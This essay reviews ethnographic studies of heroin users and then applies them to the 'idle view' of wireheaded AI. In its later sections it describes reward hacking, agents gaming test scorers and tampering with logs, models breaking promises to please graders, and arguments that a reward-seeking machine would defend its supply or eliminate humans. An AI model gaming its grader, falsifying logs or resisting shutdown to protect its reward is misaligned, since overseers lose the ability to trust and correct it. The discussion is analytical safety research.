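The case histories in Dai's 1937 Chicago study emphasised dependence and withdrawal from responsibility, but Winick reports that more than four-fifths of the 1,887 opiate addicts Dai studied between 1929 and 1933 had conventional occupations. Most of Dai's subjects injected the drug and had used it for over five years. Those with occupations may not have worked a full week, particularly during the Depression, but their number is hard to reconcile with the view that addicts had given up on work.

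John O'Donnell tried to find every narcotic addict he could in Kentucky and reported on 266 of them in 1969. More than 90% of the men who got their drugs legally were working effectively at established occupations. An addict's work typically improved after he found a stable source. The cost explanation predicts this, because he no longer had to spend the day looking for drugs. A man whose life was becoming more settled for other reasons might have found it easier to keep a doctor and a job, but the order of events suggests that the stable supply helped.

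Winick followed 294 regular opiate users who had jobs and were unknown to the authorities. They included 43 physicians, 72 nurses and 94 jazz musicians, and the rest worked in fields such as broadcasting and warehousing. They said drugs hardly interfered with their work, and that problems at work came mainly from interruptions in supply. Ten years later, about a third were still using. People may well overestimate how well they work while taking drugs, and Winick was arguing for a more tolerant policy. But O'Donnell found a similar pattern in a very different group.

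Even former street addicts had often held lawful jobs. Winick cites a 1976 study by David Caplovitz of 555 New Yorkers in treatment, all of whom had worked full time for at least three months while addicted. Seventy per cent had kept a full-time job for a year, and 71 per cent had used heroin at work. These figures show that some people could work full time while addicted, but they don't measure how common this was, because Caplovitz chose people who had held jobs.

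People in treatment may also give too bleak a picture, since people often enter treatment when their lives are going badly. In a New Haven study, heroin addicts outside treatment had habits as long and severe as those of treated addicts and took part in similar illegal activities to get drugs, but they functioned better socially and were less likely to be depressed.

Very inactive users, such as Tetiana in Dnipro, are also easy to miss. Morgan and Bennett summarise a typology of male narcotic users from the early 1980s that included "losers" and "moochers" (scroungers) as well as successful criminals and working addicts. David Nurco and a colleague had recruited these men through treatment and criminal justice institutions, so recruiting there may reach some unsuccessful users whom street researchers overlook.

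Street studies miss two groups of users who hustle little: those with steady jobs and those who depend on somebody else. Nobody knows how large either group is, and Winick conceded that the chance of a regular user avoiding serious harm was unknown.

### Boasting, romanticism and Waterston's criticism

Selection bias keeps us from knowing how common busy users are, but it does not cast doubt on the busy days that ethnographers watched. Boasting mainly distorts claims about skill and income. Harlem users often claimed bigger habits than their day-by-day accounts supported. But users also have reasons to exaggerate their helplessness, as some white men on Edgewater Boulevard did when they claimed to be homeless. Morgan and Bennett accept that interviewees may lie, but note that in earlier research users' accounts matched independent data reasonably well.

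Even an accurate account can be romanticized. An ethnographer who calls a burglar resourceful may be right, yet leave out the person whose home he robbed or the abscess that will make him lose his leg. One test is to remove the admiring words and see what remains. For example, Ephraim, the Harlem cop man, was clearly active on a day when he bought drugs for five people, whether or not anyone admires him for it.

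The anthropologist Alisse Waterston made a broader criticism in her dissertation, *Aspects of street addict life* (1990), and developed it in her book *Street Addicts in the Political Economy* (1993). Using material that a research team had collected on Manhattan's Lower East Side, she argued that academics, policy makers and the media had created a "myth of marginality" that street addicts belong to deviant subcultures at the edge of society. Researchers usually studied street addicts as an isolated group, but she saw them as part of New York's working poor, whom gentrification was driving out of their neighbourhoods. She examined how housing, work, the courts and medical care shaped addicts' lives.

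Her criticism applies to admiring accounts as well as contemptuous ones. When hustling is described as a special career with its own heroes, readers may overlook how much a hustler has in common with a neighbour who works two badly paid jobs. Her criticism is particularly strong against Stephens's theory of the street addict role, which explains why people return to the street largely by what other addicts expect of them, and less by whether they could afford a room elsewhere.

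An account of the wider economy cannot replace a close description of how users spend their days. High rents and low wages affected all poor people on the Lower East Side, including those who never used heroin. Such conditions cannot explain why Viktor and Myron, two users in Dnipro with equally little lawful income, had such different routines. Researchers can also describe a street career without ignoring the economy, as Preble and Casey did when they traced users' long days to the price and quality of heroin.

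### Purposeful action and free choice

Evidence that heroin users plan and work hard shows that they act purposefully, but not that they freely chose their way of life. People act purposefully when they pick means that suit an end and try others when those fail. Whether they act freely depends on what else they could do, and on whether they could give up the end if they wanted to. A father who has three days to raise a ransom for his child may be more resourceful than he has ever been, but nobody would say he chose to spend those days that way.

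If Robinson and Berridge are right, addicted people can likewise act with purpose without having chosen their aim. A man may want heroin more and more without approving of the desire, while his memory and judgement still work well enough to help him satisfy it. His skill in finding a seller would then be no evidence that he wants to go on wanting heroin. Poverty can also leave a person with only bad options, as it did Hank, Felix and Carter, who reasoned sensibly when they agreed to cut down the bushes that hid their own shelters.

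Some dependent users still had some control over how much heroin they used and when. The men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study took less when it cost more, and a mother in San Francisco said she went without it to pay for her daughter's injections. Watching people hustle cannot show whether they could have stopped altogether. How people behave when their circumstances change is better evidence. The later lives of Vietnam veterans suggest that many addicted soldiers could give up heroin once they were away from the war and its cheap supply, but most people in the street studies never had a comparable change of surroundings.

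## What the accounts imply for the idle view of reward-hijacked agents

The *idle view* is the claim that a *reward-hijacked agent* (a person, animal or machine that gets its reward directly) would stop acting on the world. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite drug addicts as evidence for or against this claim.

The idle view usually concerns a machine that learns by reinforcement. After it acts, it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually learns to act in ways that bring higher numbers. If it could set the number itself, it would no longer need to do the task. *Wireheading* means deliberately stimulating or rewriting one's own reward signal directly. The word alludes to rats that the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner fitted with electrodes in the early 1950s, so that pulling a lever stimulated the rats' brains. In The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies —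 and experts are worried* (2021), Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg report that the rats pulled the lever 1,920 times an hour.

An animal that pulls a lever every two seconds is not resting, so the idle view is more plausible if it claims only that the agent would do nothing of consequence beyond whatever small action delivers the reward.

### The case for an idle machine

Part of the case for the idle view is that a reward-hijacked agent has no motive to act. If a robot's reward cannot exceed 1 and the robot has permanently fixed it at 1, neither cleaning the kitchen nor doing anything else can increase it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

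The rest of the case concerns ability. In *AGI and Wireheading*, an online forum discussion, one participant sets out an optimistic story without endorsing it. In this story, people can't think straight during an intense high, perhaps because the brain's dopamine system is also involved in ordinary thinking. If a machine worked the same way, a flood of reward would ruin its reasoning, and someone could simply switch it off. Another participant thought that a machine able to alter its own rewards would be no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict.

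The idle view is strongest when it combines these arguments, because the machine would then gain nothing by resisting and would be too confused to do so. The view is also more convincing for simple machines than for clever ones. Tomasik (2014) argues that simple learners would wirehead only by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever, and would then get stuck and accomplish little.

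Tomasik expects more sophisticated machines to avoid wireheading because they would judge it by their present goals and see that it would stop them from achieving those goals. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the same reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He can foresee that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. If they are right, capable machines may seldom become reward-hijacked, but the idle view is about what happens to those that do.

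### Why a hijacked machine might keep acting

In his undated essay *The Wirehead Problem*, Tim Tyler objects that a wirehead's pleasure may take effort to maintain. His example is heroin addicts, who stimulate their reward systems directly but still need cash for the drug, which can lead to crime and violence. Moynihan and Sandberg add that a machine might experience bliss without an addict's stupor. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that such a machine might devote all its ingenuity to protecting the source of its reward.

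*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes this worry. It describes ideal agents with unlimited computing power that each have a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. A reinforcement learner's reward is one of its observations, so the learner can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

The agent does not know at first whether such a box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and m the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pm + (1 − P), because the reward cannot exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − m), if not before. If m is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

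Ring and Orseau's next result is harder for a defender of the idle view to accept. They allowed the environment to change the agent's program. In one special case, the program either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that takes the same action every time and sets the box to show zero. The agent therefore gets full reward for exactly as long as its original program survives. They concluded that an ideal reward learner with full knowledge of this environment would behave just like an agent designed only to survive. It could still see what was happening outside, because the box needs to replace only the reward and can let other information through. Ring and Orseau pointed out that, unlike a human drug user, this agent does not lose its capacity to reason.

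Ring and Orseau described their results as statements and arguments instead of theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. Surviving also does not always require much activity. In some environments, their survival agent stops exploring for good because exploring once proved dangerous. They suggest that another kind of agent, which pursues a fixed goal, might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

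In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues expect the worst of these outcomes. They think a machine that rewrote its own motives would probably keep the ability to preserve itself, and that the only certain way to prevent human interference is to eliminate humans. A participant in the forum discussion replied that addicts do nothing like this. They spend just enough energy hiding the habit from relatives who might intervene, and put the rest into the drug. Another participant asked why a machine with nothing else to do would stop at "just enough", since a chess player who is certain to win still makes the best move available. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that a machine whose only goal was to paint one car red could go on checking the colour and building defences around the car.

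### The argument from addiction

When people use addicts to support the idle view, their argument needs roughly these steps:

1. A dependent heroin user is a reward-hijacked agent.
2. Dependent heroin users are idle.
3. A machine that controlled its own reward would resemble them in whatever makes them idle.
4. Therefore the machine would be idle.

The ethnographies undermine the claim that dependent users are idle. Users who had to find each dose themselves were usually busy, and many users with a stable source held ordinary jobs.

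The field studies give some support to the argument about ability. Users nod after injecting heroin, and those in Philadelphia who took fentanyl mixed with xylazine could be robbed without waking. But opioids and sedatives cause this by acting on the brain, and a high reward signal does not in itself imply that a machine would lose consciousness. The sedation was also temporary, and people woke up needing money.

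It isn't obvious that a heroin user is a reward-hijacked agent. He bypasses the activities that pleasure evolved to encourage, but he can't give himself heroin whenever he likes. In that respect he is like a labourer who works all day and is paid in reward. Injecting mainly to avoid being sick, as many long-term users said they did, is not much like having a reward signal fixed at its maximum. Neither is wanting heroin intensely while getting little pleasure from it, which may happen if the theory of incentive sensitisation is right.

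The accounts show that heroin users are busy, but not that a wireheaded machine would be. A defender of the idle view can drop the comparison with addicts and rely on the argument about motive, which doesn't depend on them. Users hustle because heroin costs money, so Tyler's example applies to a machine only if maintaining the machine's reward also takes effort or resources.

### Where the comparison breaks down

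Heroin wears off within hours, and users have to get each new dose from somebody else, whereas a machine that has changed the stored value of its reward might never need to do so again. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2019), in *Emergence of addictive behaviors in reinforcement learning agents*, studied a case closer to heroin. They added a "drug" seed to the video game Snake, in which a snake moves around eating seeds, and found conditions under which simple learning programs developed addictive behavior. The snake has to find each new seed, so an addicted program keeps moving. Whether a hijacked machine resembles the snake or the car that stopped driving depends on how it receives its reward.

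Users also have motives besides heroin. They look after children, keep promises to running partners and worry about their reputations. *AGI and Wireheading* points out that addicts usually keep a strong drive not to kill their friends, which a machine might not have. A comment on *Reward button alignment* mentions that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Carter, on Edgewater Boulevard, saved half the deposit for a methadone programme, which an agent with no goal except reward would have no reason to do. The addict is therefore a poor model for such an agent, because his other motives can make him act when he has enough heroin and restrain him when he does not.

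The essay *Reward button alignment* compares an AI's reward button to an addictive drug. It predicts that the AI would work hard for each press, but would also want to seize the button and wipe out anyone who could turn it off. The first prediction has a clear parallel in heroin users, who do a great deal to get their next dose. The fieldwork doesn't support the second, which requires an agent to secure its supply far into the future, because heroin users rarely did so.

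Most of the heroin users in these accounts used up what they got on the same day or soon afterwards. Daily users in Harlem, for example, spent about as much cash as they took in. Gifts of heroin on Edgewater Boulevard were a kind of insurance, but only for the near future. Dealers like Ylva in Malmö, who protected a long-term position, were unusual. The studies are good evidence that dependent people pursue the next dose, but weak evidence that a reward-hijacked agent would stockpile or build lasting defences.

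The accounts are weak evidence that a reward-hijacked agent would not secure a long-term supply of reward. A homeless user who kept a month's heroin in his tent would risk theft and arrest, and poverty makes it hard to buy that much. Craving also makes supplies run out early. A machine might not face any of these obstacles.

### How much a secure supply is worth

A simple formula shows when an agent has reason to protect its reward. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any study of users or machines. Suppose an agent receives a reward r in each period and, after each period, loses its supply for good with probability p. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to reward one period later. At g = 0.1, a reward two periods away counts for one-hundredth of its size.

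The value V of having the supply is this period's reward r plus V multiplied by the discount factor g and by the chance 1 − p of still having the supply next period. So V = r + g(1 − p)V, which gives V = r/(1 − g(1 − p)).

| Discount factor g | Value when p = 0.05 | Value when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 16.8r | 50.3r |
| 0.1 | 1.105r | 1.110r |

Two agents can enjoy the same reward today and still differ in whether guarding it is worthwhile. A far-sighted agent would give up as much as 33 periods' reward to reduce the risk of losing it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, while a short-sighted agent would give up about half of one per cent of a single period's reward.

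With no risk, the formula becomes r/(1 − g), which is 100r for the far-sighted agent. Africa and Ting (2025) use this expression in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, with a maximum reward of 1, to prove that wireheading beats honest work. If honest work earns at most 0.8 per step, the agent gets at least 0.2 less from each honest step than from wireheading. But their proof assumes that the wireheading action is available in every state, so nothing can take it away. Under that assumption, the agent has no reason to defend anything, and the idle view could be correct. It could also be correct if the risk were real but the agent could do nothing to reduce it.

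The formula also assumes that the reward and the risk stay the same in every period, that the agent cares only about the discounted sum of its rewards, and that it knows how far it can reduce the risk. Any reward the agent gives up to guard the supply has to be subtracted from the gain, because the formula leaves it out. The formula also treats a loss of the supply as permanent, which is the most important assumption for the comparison with heroin.

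A user whose dealer goes to jail can usually find another one. If an agent with g = 0.99 goes without reward for at least one period after a loss, and then has an even chance of getting its supply back in each following period, reducing the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the value only from about 91r to 98r. That is a gain of 7 periods' reward, instead of 33 under the original formula, which treats a loss as permanent. So even a far-sighted user may have little reason to build up a reserve, and we cannot infer from his spending how he discounts the future. However, this calculation treats a period without heroin as worth nothing, and withdrawal makes it much worse than that. The original formula is a better fit for a machine that people might switch off permanently.

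Whether an AI system would look far ahead depends partly on its training. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses systems that care only about reward in the current *episode*, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. Disempowering humans would make sense to such a system only if the episode lasted long enough to carry it out. The system would resemble the short-sighted agent if the episode ended after one short task, but it would have far more reason to plan if it regarded its whole working life as one episode.

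### Reward-seeking in recent AI systems

Africa and Ting also tested small language models on judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in a sentence. The models answered and then graded their own answers. In one version of the training, a model's grade became its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained this way to summarise articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure. Some of the inflated grading was ordinary overconfidence, because models also overrated their summaries when the grade had no effect on the reward.

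Llama mostly gave up on the task, much as the idle view predicts. But another model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades and still got about three-quarters of the arithmetic right. Neither model could do anything except write an answer and a grade, so the experiment could not show whether a wireheaded system would defend its reward if somebody threatened it.

Larger systems usually have to satisfy a *grader*, a separate process that scores their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that seeks a high score and a model that tries to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of the same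 model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training documents rather than just instructions because a capable model might recognize a test and behave accordingly.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, the copy that expected a reward for finishing broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the copy that expected a reward for honesty broke it 9 per cent of the time. Earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. These versions had not yet had safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

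The o3 versions sought reward but were not idle. They could get it only through a grader's judgement, so they worked on whatever they thought the grader would reward, much as a user who cannot make heroin works for money or does jobs for a dealer. The test does not show what they would do with direct control of the reward, or whether they sought a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

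In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on OpenAI agents that had tried to learn how a test's scorer worked and get round it. This was not wireheading as defined here, because the agents were trying to make an outside program accept their cheating, not setting their own reward signal. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though, because Greenblatt (2026) notes in a short summary with the same title that the agents also tried to tamper with logs, and Africa and Ting would count interference with the measuring process itself as wireheading.

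Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a more hopeful proposal that has something in common with the idle view. It suggests that if an AI system mainly wants high scores, developers could give it high scores as long as nobody catches it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. The system would then have little to gain by seizing its reward. If cooperating gives it 99 per cent of the most it could want, and it is 90 per cent sure the developers will keep their word, then in theory it should not attempt a takeover unless it thinks its chance of success is above about 89 per cent.

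The hope is that a satisfied system would stop chasing its score and do its work properly. Addicts in Kentucky who got their drugs legally similarly kept working. But those men had other reasons to work, and the proposal likewise depends on what else the system wants. Redwood Research acknowledges that a system that secretly wanted power could pursue it more single-mindedly once the desire for reward no longer distracted it, and that the method would not remain safe for systems vastly more powerful than humanity.
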